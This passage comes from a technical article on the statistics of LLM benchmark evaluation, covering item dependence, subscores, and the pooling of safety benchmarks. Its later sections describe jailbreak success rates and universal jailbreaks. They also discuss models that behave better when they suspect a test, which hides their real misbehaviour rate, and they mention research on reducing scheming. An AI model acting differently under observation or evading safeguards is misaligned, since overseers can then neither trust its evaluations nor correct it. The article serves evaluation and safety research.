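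The average also mixes pairs from the same group with pairs from different groups. Suppose a suite has 25 groups of 40 items, with a residual correlation of 0.10 within groups and none between them. The suite's average is 0.004 because just 3.9% of all pairs are in the same group. Yet each group has a VIF of 4.9, so its 40 items provide about as much information as eight independent items. An evaluator who plans to score groups should therefore average Q3 within each group and compare the result with the average between groups.

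Q3 is a correlation across models, so it can't simply replace ρ in the standard error of one model's score, or of its change after retraining. Related models can also distort Q3. On ARC, a science test, 321 of the models came from the Mixtral family. The VIFs in the table are a warning that dependence may matter, but the VIF for a particular comparison could be much larger or smaller.

Researchers disagree about how large a Q3 value must be to indicate a problem. A cutoff of 0.2 is common, but Christensen and colleagues found studies that used cutoffs from 0.1 to 0.7. The chiropractic study accepted values from −0.37 to 0.26 as consistent with local independence.

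Christensen and colleagues simulated 10,000 datasets without local dependence for each of 204 combinations of test length, sample size and other conditions. The largest Q3 that arose by chance depended on the numbers of items, test takers and answer categories, so no single cutoff suits every test. They recommend comparing each Q3 value with the average, and simulating data from the fitted model to see how large a value to expect by chance.

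Evaluators with few models especially need this check, because with 29 independent models about one item pair in seven would have a Q3 above 0.20 by chance. Evaluators can also choose suspicious pairs from the item text before seeing the results, perhaps using the language-model similarity ratings that Huang and colleagues developed. A Q3 of 0.4 is much stronger evidence of dependence for one pair chosen in advance than for the highest of thousands.

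### Testlet and bifactor models

One way to deal with local dependence is to include it in the model. Testers call a bundle of items that share a passage or other material a *testlet*. Bradlow, Wainer and Wang (1998), in *A Bayesian Random Effects Model for Testlets*, added a term for how well each test taker does on each testlet. Applied to the one-parameter model, this gives

log(p / (1 − p)) = θ − b + γ,

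where p is the probability of passing and γ is a separate number for each combination of language model and group. It is positive when the language model does better on the group than its ability predicts. The average of γ across test takers is zero, and its variance measures how strongly the group's items depend on one another. If the variance is zero, only the one-parameter model remains.

Suppose γ has a standard deviation of 0.7. A language model one standard deviation above average on the group then passes 67% of the items it would otherwise pass half the time. For items of that difficulty, the residual correlation is about 0.10, as in the example of 25 groups. An ordinary item response model treats the extra passes as independent evidence of ability. A testlet model attributes some of them to γ and gives a wider margin of error for θ. Bradlow and colleagues applied both kinds of model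 to an SAT exam. In simulations, they found the bias in precision depended on how much the testlet effects varied and how the test was divided into testlets.

A *bifactor model* is more flexible. Each item depends on general ability and on one group factor, with a separate weight for each:

log(p / (1 − p)) = aθ + cu − b,

where u is the language model's level on the group factor, and a and c are the item's two weights. The factors are uncorrelated by design, so u describes only what is specific to the group. The testlet model is a special case in which a and c have the same ratio for every item in a group. In a bifactor model, one question in a "physics" group can depend mainly on general ability while another depends mainly on physics. If c is close to zero for most of the items, there is little reason to give the group its own score.

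Testlet models need a lot of data. Fox, Wenzel and Klotzke point out in *The Bayesian Covariance Structure Model for Testlets* that a testlet model needs enough items in each testlet to estimate the testlet effects, and enough test takers to estimate the variance of those effects. The usual version also allows only positive dependence between items in a testlet, so it would not suit opposing pairs of harmful and harmless prompts.

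More complex item response models have not always worked better for language models. Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025), in *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, fitted item response models to results from 102 language models on six benchmarks. A separate one-ability model for each benchmark worked better than models with several abilities or one model for all the benchmarks together. Li and colleagues found that an earlier project's model fitted very badly, which they attributed to estimating up to 15 abilities from 395 language models.

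Land and Bikel (2026) use a simpler procedure in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, which evaluators could copy more easily. They tested 114 models on 20,986 items in 32 subsets and estimated one overall ability for each model. Then they kept the item properties fixed and re-estimated each model's ability on each subset, pulling the estimate towards the overall one to limit noise. The differences between the subset and overall estimates play much the same role as γ. Reward models, which developers train to score other models' answers, did better than their own average on tests of which answer people prefer and worse on mathematics. Most of these differences were between 0.2 and 0.5 units.

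An evaluator who has too few models to analyse single items can average the items in each group and fit a factor model to the averages. Federiakin (2025) took this approach in *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology*, using 3,792 models and six benchmarks. If two group averages still correlate after the evaluator accounts for the general factor, the groups may share a narrower skill. However, the averages can't show dependence between items within a group.

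### Haberman's criterion

A group effect may be real but too small, or too poorly measured, to be worth reporting. A *subscore* is a score on one part of a test, and the true subscore is the average the test taker would get over many equivalent versions of that part. *When Can Subscores Have Value?* (Haberman, 2008) proposes reporting a subscore only if it predicts the true subscore better than the total score does.

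A total score can predict a science subscore better than the science questions do. The total measures a slightly different ability, but it can measure that ability far more precisely because it has many more items.

Sinharay, Puhan and Haberman (2011), in *An NCME Instructional Module on Subscores*, explain the calculation. It compares how much of the variation in true subscores each score explains, from 0 for none to 1 for all. For the subscore, this share equals its *reliability*, the correlation between scores on two equivalent versions. For the total score,

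share explained = (correlation between true subscore and true total)² × reliability of the total.

Suppose a suite has four groups of equal size, each with a subscore reliability of 0.70, and every pair of true subscores has the same correlation. Doubling the number of items in each group raises the reliability to 0.82. The table shows the shares explained for the original suite, then for the doubled one.

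| Correlation between true subscores | Subscore | Total score | Subscore, doubled suite | Total score, doubled suite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.61 | 0.82 | 0.65 |
| 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.82 | 0.76 |
| 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.87 |

At a correlation of 0.60, the subscores are worth reporting. At 0.75, they are worth reporting only if the evaluator doubles the number of items, and at 0.90 doubling isn't enough. *Module 38 Subscores III Predicting Subscore Value* (2025) compares the value of a subscore with that of the total as a ratio, which must exceed 1 for the subscore to be more valuable. At a correlation of 0.75, the ratio is 0.97 with the original number of items.

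Many real subscores fail. Sinharay and colleagues examined an exam for prospective primary-school teachers with 30 questions in each of four subjects. Only the mathematics subscore passed, with 0.85 against 0.76 for the total. The science subscore failed, with 0.72 against 0.79 for the total.

To illustrate this, they split the mathematics and science questions into three short forms with ten questions on each subject. Of the 6,035 candidates whose science scores were in the bottom quarter on the first form, 34% scored above the bottom quarter on the second form and 49% did on the third. Adding the ten mathematics questions also improved the prediction of science scores. The combined score on the second form had a correlation of 0.50 with the science score on the first, compared with 0.42 for the second form's science score alone.

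Sinharay and colleagues also describe a survey of 25 exams, 16 of which had no subscore that passed. Simulations in the same study suggested that, to pass, a subscore needs roughly 20 items and a correlation with other subscores below about 0.85. These are only rough guides. In one fifth-grade reading test, a 55-item subscore still failed, with 0.85 against 0.87.

The limit of 0.85 applies to the correlation between true subscores, which is higher than the correlation between the noisy observed scores. To estimate the true correlation, the analyst divides the observed correlation by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities. If two subscores each have a reliability of 0.50, an observed correlation of 0.45 corresponds to a true correlation of 0.90, so subscores that appear to measure different things can measure nearly the same thing. Noise may have hidden a strong correlation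 in MMLU too. Li and colleagues found a correlation of 0.44 between models' accuracy rankings in college and high-school chemistry, but 0.90 between rankings by estimated ability.

A subscore is more reliable when the language models being compared differ widely, so one that works on a broad leaderboard may be useless for comparing five leading models. Local dependence also inflates reliability estimates. If an evaluator estimates reliability by comparing random halves of a group, questions on the same passage will fall into both halves and make the halves agree more closely. All the questions on a passage should therefore go into the same half.

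A weighted average of the subscore and the total often predicts the true subscore better than either alone, as it did for all four subjects in the teachers' exam. Sinharay and colleagues give the example of a candidate who scored 12 in mathematics, where the mean was 19.4, but was close to average overall. The estimate of her true score was 13.1 from the subscore, 18.3 from the total and 14.4 from both. In a safety evaluation, this method could hide the failure that the evaluator is looking for, because it would pull an unusually poor refusal score towards the level that the model's other results predict.

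Haberman's criterion is about describing differences among test takers, so a group of items that fails it can still be useful for testing whether one model changed after retraining.

### Common causes and checklists

Items can belong together because one trait affects all of them, or because an evaluator needs to know about each of them. *A critical review of scoring options for clinical measurement tools* describes the first case as a *reflective* model, in which

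yᵢ = λᵢη + εᵢ.

Here yᵢ is the score on item i, η is the trait, λᵢ is the strength of its effect on the item, and εᵢ is error. Forty word problems might reflect arithmetic ability in this way. In a *formative* model, the items instead determine the quantity of interest:

η = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + ζ,

where each w is the weight of an item x and ζ covers causes missing from the list. *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (2025) sets out both kinds of model for AI evaluation.

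A checklist works like a formative model. Before a release, a developer might check whether an AI model refuses to help with explosives and whether it keeps private data out of its answers. It could easily do one and not the other, and the risk of releasing it depends on both.

A low correlation between items is a serious problem only for a group that is supposed to have a common cause. If the scores in the reflective equation have a variance of 1, the correlation between items i and j is λᵢλⱼ. When nearly all the correlations are close to zero, the items can hardly depend on a shared trait. The reliability of a mean of m items is

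mρ / (1 + (m − 1)ρ),

which is 0.69 for 20 items with an average correlation of 0.10, but only 0.17 if the correlation is 0.01. In the second case, about five-sixths of the variation in the group score is noise or specific to single items.

The formative equation does not require the items to correlate. *Reflective, formative, hybrid, and composite measurement models in social science research* states that internal consistency does not test the validity of such items. More relevant checks include whether the items cover the subject and how much the result changes when the analyst omits one. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) reports that some safety benchmarks correlate negatively across models. This would be a warning sign if the benchmarks were supposed to measure a common trait, but it can be acceptable in a checklist.

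Correlation between items made group scores less precise in the earlier calculations, but it can also be evidence that a group measures something. It supports the score when the items correlate because they all depend on the skill in the group's name. If they correlate only because they share a passage or an answer format, the evaluator should model or remove that correlation.

General ability can make all items correlate with one another, so high correlation within a group is not enough to justify labeling it as a skill. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* therefore requires measures of the same skill to correlate more with one another than with measures of different skills. If reading items correlate at 0.30 on average both with one another and with mathematics items, the results give no reason to report reading separately.

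Federiakin argues that benchmark developers usually take a third approach. They seem to treat their items as a representative sample of every aspect of a skill, so they write as many as they can. But a skill such as mathematical reasoning can appear in endless situations, so nobody can prove that a collection of items represents all of it. Federiakin considers this approach suitable for some purposes and the common-cause approach for others. An evaluator should choose between a skill score and a checklist before seeing the correlations. Otherwise the evaluator could too easily relabel a group as a checklist after it fails as a skill score.

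### Items that nearly every model passes

Checks based on correlation stop working when items are *saturated*, meaning that nearly every model passes them. If every model passes an item, its score never varies, so its correlation with other items is undefined.

Correlations are also unreliable for items that only a few models fail. Suppose 100 models take two items and each item has two failures. If four different models fail, the correlation is −0.02. If one model fails both items and two others fail one each, it is 0.49. The estimate therefore depends on a single shared failure, which would occur by chance about 4% of the time.

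Unequal pass rates also limit how high the correlation can be. Truong and colleagues list this as a known weakness of the correlation between an item and the total score. When 98% of models pass one item and 50% pass another, the correlation between the two items can be at most 0.14, even if every model that fails the easy item also fails the hard one. The *tetrachoric correlation* avoids this limit by assuming that a continuous, normally distributed ability underlies each pass or failure. However, it becomes unstable when no model has some combination of results, such as failing both items.

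Saturated items also provide little information about ability. In the one-parameter model, an item's information is p(1 − p), where p is the evaluated model's chance of passing. This is 0.25 when p is 0.5 and about 0.01 when p is 0.99, so about 25 items of the second kind provide as much information as one of the first.

The problem is widespread. Zhou and colleagues analysed 41,871 items from 11 benchmarks. The highest difficulties rarely exceeded 1.0, while the best models in their study, including DeepSeek-V3, had abilities well above 3, and current models are stronger. For an item with average discrimination of 1 and no guessing, a model whose ability is two units above the item's difficulty has a pass rate of 88%, and most of the items were much easier than that.

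Safety items are especially prone to saturation. Land and Bikel removed 1,685 items, 8% of their total, because every generative model gave the same answer. Most were items that every model got right, and a large share came from safety subsets. Li and colleagues also removed items with an average accuracy above 95% and items that correlated poorly with the total score, so their low Q3 averages describe only the remaining items.

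Saturated items can have a low correlation even if they would all fail together. If every model refuses all 50 prompts built from one template, the evaluator can't tell from the results whether a new way of evading safeguards would work on one prompt or all 50. The evaluator has to rely on the shared template and treat the 50 prompts as a single cluster. The group can still be worth keeping, because a failure on an item that every earlier model passed is important.

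### Choosing how to report a group

Duplicate items should be removed first because they raise Q3 and reliability, which could make a weak group look worth reporting. The remaining choices depend on how the group's items relate to one another and to the rest of the suite.

| Decision | When it is suitable | What to report |
|---|---|---|
| Drop duplicates | Two items have nearly the same content, and their Q3 is far above the average for the group | One of the items, or their average counted as one item |
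| Pool | Q3 is no higher within the group than between groups, and the total score predicts the true subscore at least as well as the subscore does | The suite score only |
| Pool with a group effect | Q3 is clearly higher within the group, or the items share a source, but the subscore fails Haberman's criterion | The suite score, with a testlet term or a clustered standard error |
| Report separately | The subscore passes Haberman's criterion, or the group is a checklist that matters for a decision | The group's own score and margin of error, with the item results if it is a checklist |

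## What pooling does to safety evaluations

Evaluators deciding how to report a group usually assume its label is accurate. That assumption is riskier with safety benchmarks than with capability benchmarks, because tests meant to measure the same safety concept often rank models quite differently.

### Same label, different rankings

Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, tested 53 models on 56 benchmarks, 17 for capability and 39 for safety. They gave benchmarks with similar stated aims the same label, such as reasoning, bias or refusal. They then dropped four benchmarks on which the best model barely beat the median one, and four on which scores seemed to depend more on following the answer format than on ability. The main analysis used the other 48.

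For each pair of benchmarks, they calculated the correlation between the two rankings of the models. The rankings were usually similar when the benchmarks shared a capability label, but often differed when they shared a safety label. For refusal, safety detection and bias, many of the correlations were close to zero or negative. On average, same-label correlations were 0.29 higher for capability than for safety. The gap was 0.21 among models released before October 2024 and 0.38 among later ones, so older, weaker models don't account for it.

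Desai and colleagues also compared item results on the 37 benchmarks with pass-or-fail items. For each pair of benchmarks, they fitted the one-parameter item response model twice, once with a single ability per language model and once with a separate ability for each benchmark. They hid a fifth of the results and measured how well each version predicted them using the AUC, the chance that the fitted model gives a random pass a higher probability than a random failure. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

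| Pair of benchmarks | Gain in AUC from separate abilities |
|---|---|
| Same capability label | 0.012 |
| Same safety label | 0.032 |
| Both refusal | 0.021 |
| Both over-refusal | 0.010 |
| One refusal, one over-refusal | 0.062 |
| One ethics, one capability | 0.012 |

Modeling separate abilities helped more within safety labels than within capability labels, though both gains are small. Desai and colleagues resampled the items but kept the same 53 models, so their 95% interval for the safety figure, 0.0319 to 0.0326, is too narrow for a claim about models in general.

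A small gain doesn't validate a label either. Excluding summarization, benchmarks with different capability labels correlated as strongly as benchmarks with the same label. This would happen if they all depended mainly on general ability.

Desai and colleagues caution that weak correlations don't prove that safety benchmarks are badly made. A safety concept may have several dimensions, and what counts as safe can depend on the task, the user and the setting. They give the example of the Apgar score, which combines five signs to assess newborns. Like the items in the checklists described earlier, these signs need not correlate.

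Pooling such benchmarks makes the result depend on how many items each one contributes. Suppose model A passes 90% of one refusal benchmark and 60% of another, and model B passes 70% and 85%. If the first benchmark has 500 items and the second has 100, the pooled score is 85% for A and 72.5% for B. If the sizes are reversed, B leads 82.5% to 65%.

### Scoring formats and judges

Benchmarks can also correlate because evaluators score them in the same way. Desai and colleagues tried to predict the correlation between two benchmarks from whether they shared a label and a scoring format. The formats were multiple choice, free response scored by exact matching, and free response judged by a language model. The coefficient was 0.275 for format and 0.138 for label. When they reduced the formats to two, judged by a language model or not, the coefficient for format rose to 0.526 and the one for label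 fell to −0.058.

The coefficients make the evidence for a format effect look stronger than it is. The analysis covered benchmarks labelled reasoning, comprehension and refusal. All but one of the refusal benchmarks used a judge, and none of the others did, so a regression can barely separate the effect of using a judge from the effect of testing refusal. The exception, a multiple-choice refusal test, ranked models more like other multiple-choice tests than like other refusal tests. That is some evidence for a format effect, but it comes from a single benchmark.

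The bias benchmarks provide a better comparison, because several of them have separate scores for race and gender. Race and gender scores from the same benchmark correlated more strongly than gender scores from different benchmarks, by 0.72 on average. If the scores measured racial bias and gender bias, the gender scores should have correlated more strongly. The items in a "gender bias" group drawn from several benchmarks would therefore have little in common.

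BBQ, a widely used bias benchmark, appears to depend heavily on reasoning. A typical item describes two people who go to the gym together and asks which of them is strong. The correct answer is that the text doesn't say. A model may wrongly choose the man because of a stereotype, or because it reasons poorly. On average, BBQ accuracy's absolute correlation with reasoning benchmarks was 0.15 higher than with other bias benchmarks (95% interval 0.07 to 0.23), though the latter was easy to exceed because bias benchmarks correlate so weakly with one another. Desai and colleagues found that BBQ accuracy was the only bias result reported at the release of GPT-5 and of Claude Sonnet 4.6, so a gain in reasoning could have been mistaken for a reduction in bias.

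Scoring rules can create other false groups. The bAbI prompt called for a one-word answer, but 52 of the 1,000 items required a two-step route, such as "west north". Forty-seven models failed all 52. An analyst who clustered the responses might have concluded that these models couldn't work out routes. On WMDP, a test of hazardous knowledge, Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 666 of 1,000 questions, and each refusal counted as a wrong answer. A low WMDP score can therefore mean either that a model lacks dangerous knowledge or that it refuses to share it, and a clever attack could get past only the refusal.

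Judges add errors of their own. *FUSE* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 commercial models on chemical and biological misuse and compared its judge, GPT-4o-mini, with three human experts. On a 100-point scale, the judge rated the models' resistance to persuasion 23.8 points higher than the experts did, which made the models look safer. It also rated the usefulness of harmful answers 18.4 points higher, which made them look more dangerous. The judge typically overrated resistance by 3.5 points in conversations that the experts considered safe, but by 46 points in unsafe ones. This uneven error makes bad models look closer to good ones. Jin and colleagues therefore use the judge to rank models, not to measure absolute risk.

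Their scoring also gave nearly full marks for resistance when a model returned an empty reply, which usually meant that a filter around the model had blocked the reply. Claude Opus 4.8 returned nothing in 78.6% of turns and scored 99.6. Giving zero to every conversation with only empty replies would have lowered its score to 23.7. Neither score measures the model's own resistance, because the filter decided most outcomes.

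### Refusal against over-refusal

In Desai and colleagues' data, models that did well on refusal benchmarks tended to do badly on over-refusal benchmarks, which test whether models refuse harmless requests. The average correlation was −0.42, and replacing the judge on four benchmarks changed it only to −0.48. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* found a stronger negative correlation among 134 models. Results on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, two sets of harmful requests, correlated at 0.89 with each other, but between −0.77 and −0.67 with results on OR-Bench-Hard, a set of harmless requests that look harmful.

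Averaging two such scores removes much of the difference between models. If each score has a standard deviation of σ, the earlier formula for the variance of a mean gives their average a standard deviation of 0.71σ when the scores are uncorrelated, 0.54σ when their correlation is −0.42, and 0.34σ when it is −0.77. At −0.77, a very cautious model and a very permissive one could have almost the same "safety score".

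The same cancellation can hide the effect of retraining. Suppose a suite has 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts. Before retraining, the model refuses 80% of the harmful prompts and answers 80% of the harmless ones. Afterwards, it refuses 95% of the harmful prompts but answers only 65% of the harmless ones. The suite average is 80% both times, so a test based on the average does not detect the change.

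A non-directional statistic would detect the change. If the items are independent, the improvement on harmful prompts is 3.3 standard errors and the decline on harmless ones is 2.4. The squares of these numbers sum to about 16.6. If there were no real change, the sum would average 2 and reach 16.6 only about once in 4,000 comparisons.

In this case, though, the evaluator knows in advance which way the results on each kind of prompt should move. Counting refusals on all 200 prompts, as in a directional statistic with reversed signs, shows a rise from 50% to 65%, or 3.9 standard errors. That is stronger evidence, and it shows that the model became more cautious. A non-directional statistic is more useful when the evaluator can't predict the directions, as when retraining might make a model stricter about fraud and laxer about weapons. It can show that something changed, but the evaluator must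 then examine the separate results to learn whether the model became safer.

The AUC gain of 0.062 for pairs of refusal and over-refusal benchmarks doesn't necessarily show that the two depend on separate traits. The shared-ability model assumes that a higher ability raises the score on both benchmarks, so it can't represent a single trait that raises one and lowers the other. For this reason, Desai and colleagues reversed the scores of privacy and unsafe-behaviour benchmarks before comparing them with capability benchmarks. If they didn't also reverse the over-refusal scores, a single trait of caution could produce much of the gain. Whether one trait or two are involved, an evaluator should report the refusal and over-refusal rates side by side.

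### Safety scores that follow capability

A safety group's score can also rise simply because a model is more capable. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) gave that name to presenting progress in capability as progress in safety.

They first standardized models' scores on 12 capability benchmarks and calculated the first principal component, as PLAGE does for genes. This component captured 70.8% of the variation among 26 chat models, and each model's value on it served as its capability score. They then calculated the correlation between the models' capability scores and their scores on each safety benchmark.

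For MT-Bench, a set of 80 conversational questions that researchers used to measure alignment with human preferences, the correlation was 0.79. The capability benchmarks themselves had an average correlation of only 0.68 with one another, so MT-Bench looked like another capability test. Ren and colleagues advised developers of safety benchmarks to report this correlation. They added that a low correlation doesn't make a benchmark good, since a test that measured nothing would also have one.

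Their models, such as Llama-3 70B, are now out of date, but *One Capability or Many?* (2026) still finds a general factor in recent models, with the first component accounting for 79.4% of the variation in their scores. The link between capability and safety may be less stable. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) reports a correlation of −0.45 between capability and results on misalignment for 21 older models, and 0.07 for 19 newer ones. With so few models, a difference that large would arise by chance about one time in ten, so the link may not have weakened. Still, evaluators can't assume that a correlation measured on old models holds for new ones.

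In the same study, models with similar capability differed in safety depending on which organization had built them, so safety scores can contain information beyond capability. To find it, an evaluator has to check each group of benchmarks separately, because a pooled score may hide how its parts relate to capability. In Desai and colleagues' data, privacy and unsafe-behaviour benchmarks had strong negative correlations with capability, while some other safety benchmarks behaved much like capability tests. If half of a suite has a correlation of 0.6 with capability and the other half −0.6, the average may be unrelated to capability even though both halves are correlated with it.

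### Duplicated harmful prompts

Evaluators often test a model's safeguards with a fixed list of harmful requests and report the attack success rate, the share of requests for which an attack gets the model to comply. Many of these lists contain near-duplicates. *Intent Laundering* (Golchin and Wetter, 2026) compared every pair of AdvBench's 520 prompts and found that more than 45% had a near-duplicate, with a similarity of at least 0.95 out of 1. At a looser threshold of 0.85, only about 11% of the prompts were unique, compared with nearly 94% in a sample of the same size from GSM8K. HarmBench was much less repetitive, with 16% duplicates at the same threshold. *HarmMetric Eval* (2025) gathered more than 22,000 harmful prompts from existing collections, then used clustering to choose a smaller, less repetitive set.

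Duplicates affect both a success rate and its precision. Jin and colleagues' 200 harm queries include ten groups of near-copies, with 12, 9, 7, 4, 3, 3, 3, 3, 2 and 2 members. Counting each group once leaves 162 distinct queries, so the researchers estimate that a naive confidence interval is too narrow by a factor of √(200/162), or 1.11.

That factor would be right if each group counted once in the average. In a plain average over all 200 queries, the largest group counts 12 times. If copies always succeed or fail together, the VIF is the sum of the squared group sizes divided by the number of queries:

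(12² + 9² + 7² + 4² + 4 × 3² + 2 × 2² + 152) / 200 = 2.43.

The 152 queries without copies each contribute 1. The interval should therefore be √2.43, or 1.56, times as wide, and the 200 queries give the same precision as about 82 independent ones. For a model that complies with 77% of the queries, the 95% margin of error rises from 5.8 to 9.1 percentage points. If the copies have a correlation of 0.5 instead of 1, the factor is 1.31.

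The success rate shifts when models treat duplicated requests differently from the rest. Claude Opus 4.5 failed to comply with 46 of the 200 queries (23.0%). When Jin and colleagues gave each group of copies the weight of one query, the rate rose to 46 out of 162 (28.4%). All 46 failures must therefore have been on queries without copies, so counting every copy made the model look more compliant than it was.

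In AdvBench, duplication could have the opposite effect. Suppose 57 prompts are unique and the other 463 are variations on about 46 familiar requests, such as how to commit identity theft. If an attack succeeds on 2% of the familiar requests and 30% of the unique ones, the success rate over all 520 prompts is about 5%. Counting each distinct request once gives about 17%. Golchin and Wetter warn of overly optimistic results like this, but the error can go either way, so an evaluator can't tell its direction without reweighting.

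A model may refuse one variant of a request and answer another, even when the wording is similar. An evaluator who wants to know how much phrasing matters can keep the variants and average the results for each request.

### Rare, severe failures

The strongest objection to averaging safety results is that one failure can matter more than many successes. Suppose two models each receive 100 dangerous requests, and a grader scores every answer for harm from 0 to 100. Model A gives textbook-level answers, worth 10 points each, to 30 of the requests. Model B refuses 97 and gives complete instructions, worth 100 points each, for the other three. Both models have an average harm score of 3, so the average hides the fact that only B gave out a working method.

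Jin and colleagues partly avoid this problem by reporting both how often a model complies and how harmful its answers are when it does. Claude 3 Haiku complied with 97% of the harm queries, and its answers had an average severity of 69.3. Claude Opus 4.5 complied with 77%, with an average severity of 75.7. The product of the two numbers is 67 for Haiku and 58 for Opus, so the newer model seems safer overall, although its answers were more useful to an attacker on average. But severity is still averaged over the compliant answers, so three extreme answers among 150 mild ones could go unnoticed.

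The usual remedy is to report the worst result, or the number of severe failures, beside the group score. Both have weaknesses. The worst result depends on how many attempts the evaluator makes. If a model fails severely in one attempt out of 1,000, an evaluator who makes 100 attempts has about a 10% chance of seeing a failure, and one who makes 5,000 has about a 99% chance. Evaluators should compare worst results only between models tested on the same items with the same number of attempts. A single grading mistake can also create a false worst result, so a person should read every answer that a judge marks as severe.

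Counts are less fragile, but they carry little information when failures are rare. Suppose one version of a model has eight severe failures and the next has three on an equal number of independent attempts. A split at least that uneven would occur 23% of the time even if both versions had the same failure rate, so the evaluator can't conclude that the new version is safer. This is one reason to keep the group score, which uses all the items and can reveal a trend before severe failures become common enough to count.

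If a model has no failures in n independent attempts, the 95% upper limit on its failure rate is about 3/n. The limit is 0.6% for 520 prompts, but 2.9% if those prompts contain only 103 distinct requests. Even a 0.6% failure rate would mean 6,000 failures in a million such requests.

Evaluators can also search for the worst case directly. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has experts look for a *universal jailbreak*, a single method that gets around a model's safety rules in general. The government's announcement *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* states that the time needed to find one rose from minutes to several hours between generations of models, although testers found some way past the safeguards of every system. As with saturated items, a perfect average on a fixed list of prompts does not show whether such a method exists.

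### Suspicion of being tested

Some errors affect every item in a suite at once. If a model behaves better when it suspects a test, its score describes how it behaves under observation. Write τ for the rate at which the model misbehaves in ordinary use, b for the change that suspicion causes, and eᵢ for the noise in item i. The result on the item is then

yᵢ = τ + b + eᵢ,

and if the noise has variance σ², the mean of m items has an expected squared error of

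b² + (σ² × VIF)/m.

Adding items shrinks the second term but not the first. Analysts can't detect b with any VIF formula either, because they estimate correlation from differences between items, and b is the same for every item.

In some tests, models now very often consider whether they are being evaluated. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes the institute's tests of models before their release. In one of these tests, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 in 96% of episodes considered whether it was being evaluated. A model can consider this possibility without believing it, and a model that believes it may still behave normally. But there is some evidence that suspicion affects results. The research digest *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights September 25* describes a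 training method that greatly reduced scheming, or covert misbehaviour, and attributes part of the improvement to models' awareness of being evaluated.

Suppose a model misbehaves in 8% of episodes when it doesn't suspect a test and in 2% when it does. If it suspects a test in 96% of evaluation episodes, its measured rate will be about 2.2%. The standard error is about 0.5 percentage points with 1,000 independent episodes and 0.05 with 100,000. The larger sample makes the 2.2% estimate more precise, but the model still misbehaves in 8% of episodes when it doesn't suspect a test.

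Comparing two models on the same items solves the problem only if suspicion affects both equally. If an older model has the same two rates but is suspicious in only 20% of episodes, its measured rate is 6.8%. The newer model then appears three times as safe, although the two would behave identically in ordinary use. A competitive test can have the same problem, because suspicion may improve a model's behaviour on safety items without changing its answers to mathematics questions. The difference will then look like a gain specific to safety.

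An evaluator could look only at the episodes in which the model showed no suspicion. With 1,000 episodes and a suspicion rate of 96%, that leaves 40. Three failures among them would give a 95% interval for the failure rate of about 3% to 20%. These 40 episodes may also be unrepresentative, perhaps because their tasks were especially ordinary. The evaluator must rely on the model's written reasoning to identify them, and AISI warns that several properties that make models possible to monitor are weakening.

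Changing the test is more promising than adding items. AISI used Petri, Anthropic's open-source testing framework, to simulate a coding agent working inside an AI company. Models considered the possibility of a test much less often in this simulation than in the original framework. AISI also gave the models tasks from its own staff's real use of a coding agent, to find out how much of the suspicion came from the tasks.

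Using several test environments would also let an evaluator estimate how much the results depend on the environment. The environments are the clusters in that estimate, so 1,000 items in each of three environments give a sample size of three. If models recognize all three as tests, similar results across them don't show that the models would behave the same way outside a test.

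## From item results to a table of group results

Suppose a developer wants to know whether a new version of a model is better than the old one at reading reports of clinical trials. The developer has a suite of 1,000 reading questions, five on each of 200 documents. The documents are of ten types, and clinical trial reports account for 20 documents and 100 questions. Both versions answer every question once, with a separate conversation for each question.

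### One group, three tests

A question's change is 1 if only the new version answers it correctly, −1 if only the old version does, and 0 otherwise. On the trial reports, the change was 1 for 19 questions, −1 for 7 and 0 for 74. The mean change is (19 − 7)/100 = 0.12, or 12 percentage points. The variance is 26/100 − 0.12² = 0.246, so the standard deviation is about 0.50.

If the developer treats the questions as independent, the calculation is

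standard error = 0.50/√100 = 0.050; z = 0.12/0.050 = 2.4; p = 0.016.

But the gains and losses bunch together by document.

| Net change on a document's five questions | +4 | +3 | +2 | +1 | 0 | −1 | −3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of documents | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 9 | 2 | 1 |

The average net change per document is 0.6. If the questions on a document were independent, the squared deviations from 0.6 would add up to about 100 × 0.246 = 24.6. They actually add up to 48.8, so the VIF is about 2. Since 1 + (5 − 1)ρ = 2, the correlation within documents is 0.25. The corrected calculation is

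standard error = 0.050 × √2 = 0.071; z = 0.12/0.071 = 1.70; p = 0.09.

The developer would probably not notice this correlation without grouping the questions by document. The 100 questions form 4,950 pairs, only 200 of which share a document. If the other pairs are uncorrelated, the average correlation is 0.25 × 200/4,950 = 0.0101. Using this average gives the same VIF, 1 + 99 × 0.0101 = 2. In a correlation matrix computed from 30 such model comparisons, chance alone would move each entry by about 0.19 in either direction, which would hide an average of 0.01.

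The third test compares the trial reports with the other 900 questions, of which 136 gained and 91 lost. Their mean change is 0.05, and they have the same standard deviation and the same correlation within documents. Their standard error is 0.50 × √(2/900) = 0.024, so

difference = 0.12 − 0.05 = 0.07; standard error = √(0.071² + 0.024²) = 0.075; z = 0.94; p = 0.35.

| Test | Estimate (points) | 95% interval | p | What the developer can claim |
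|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | +12 | 2 to 22 | 0.016 | The new version does better on these 100 questions |
| Self-contained, corrected | +12 | −2 to 26 | 0.09 | Nothing firm about trial reports in general |
| Competitive, corrected | +7 | −8 to 22 | 0.35 | No evidence that trial reports gained more than other documents |

The naive result supports its narrow claim because the questions are fixed. If anything, its standard error is too large for that claim, because it also includes real differences between questions in how much their results changed. *New Report*, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), summarizes the NIST publication *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026). It distinguishes *benchmark accuracy*, performance on the questions in the benchmark, from *generalized accuracy*, performance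 on the wider population of similar questions. Two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

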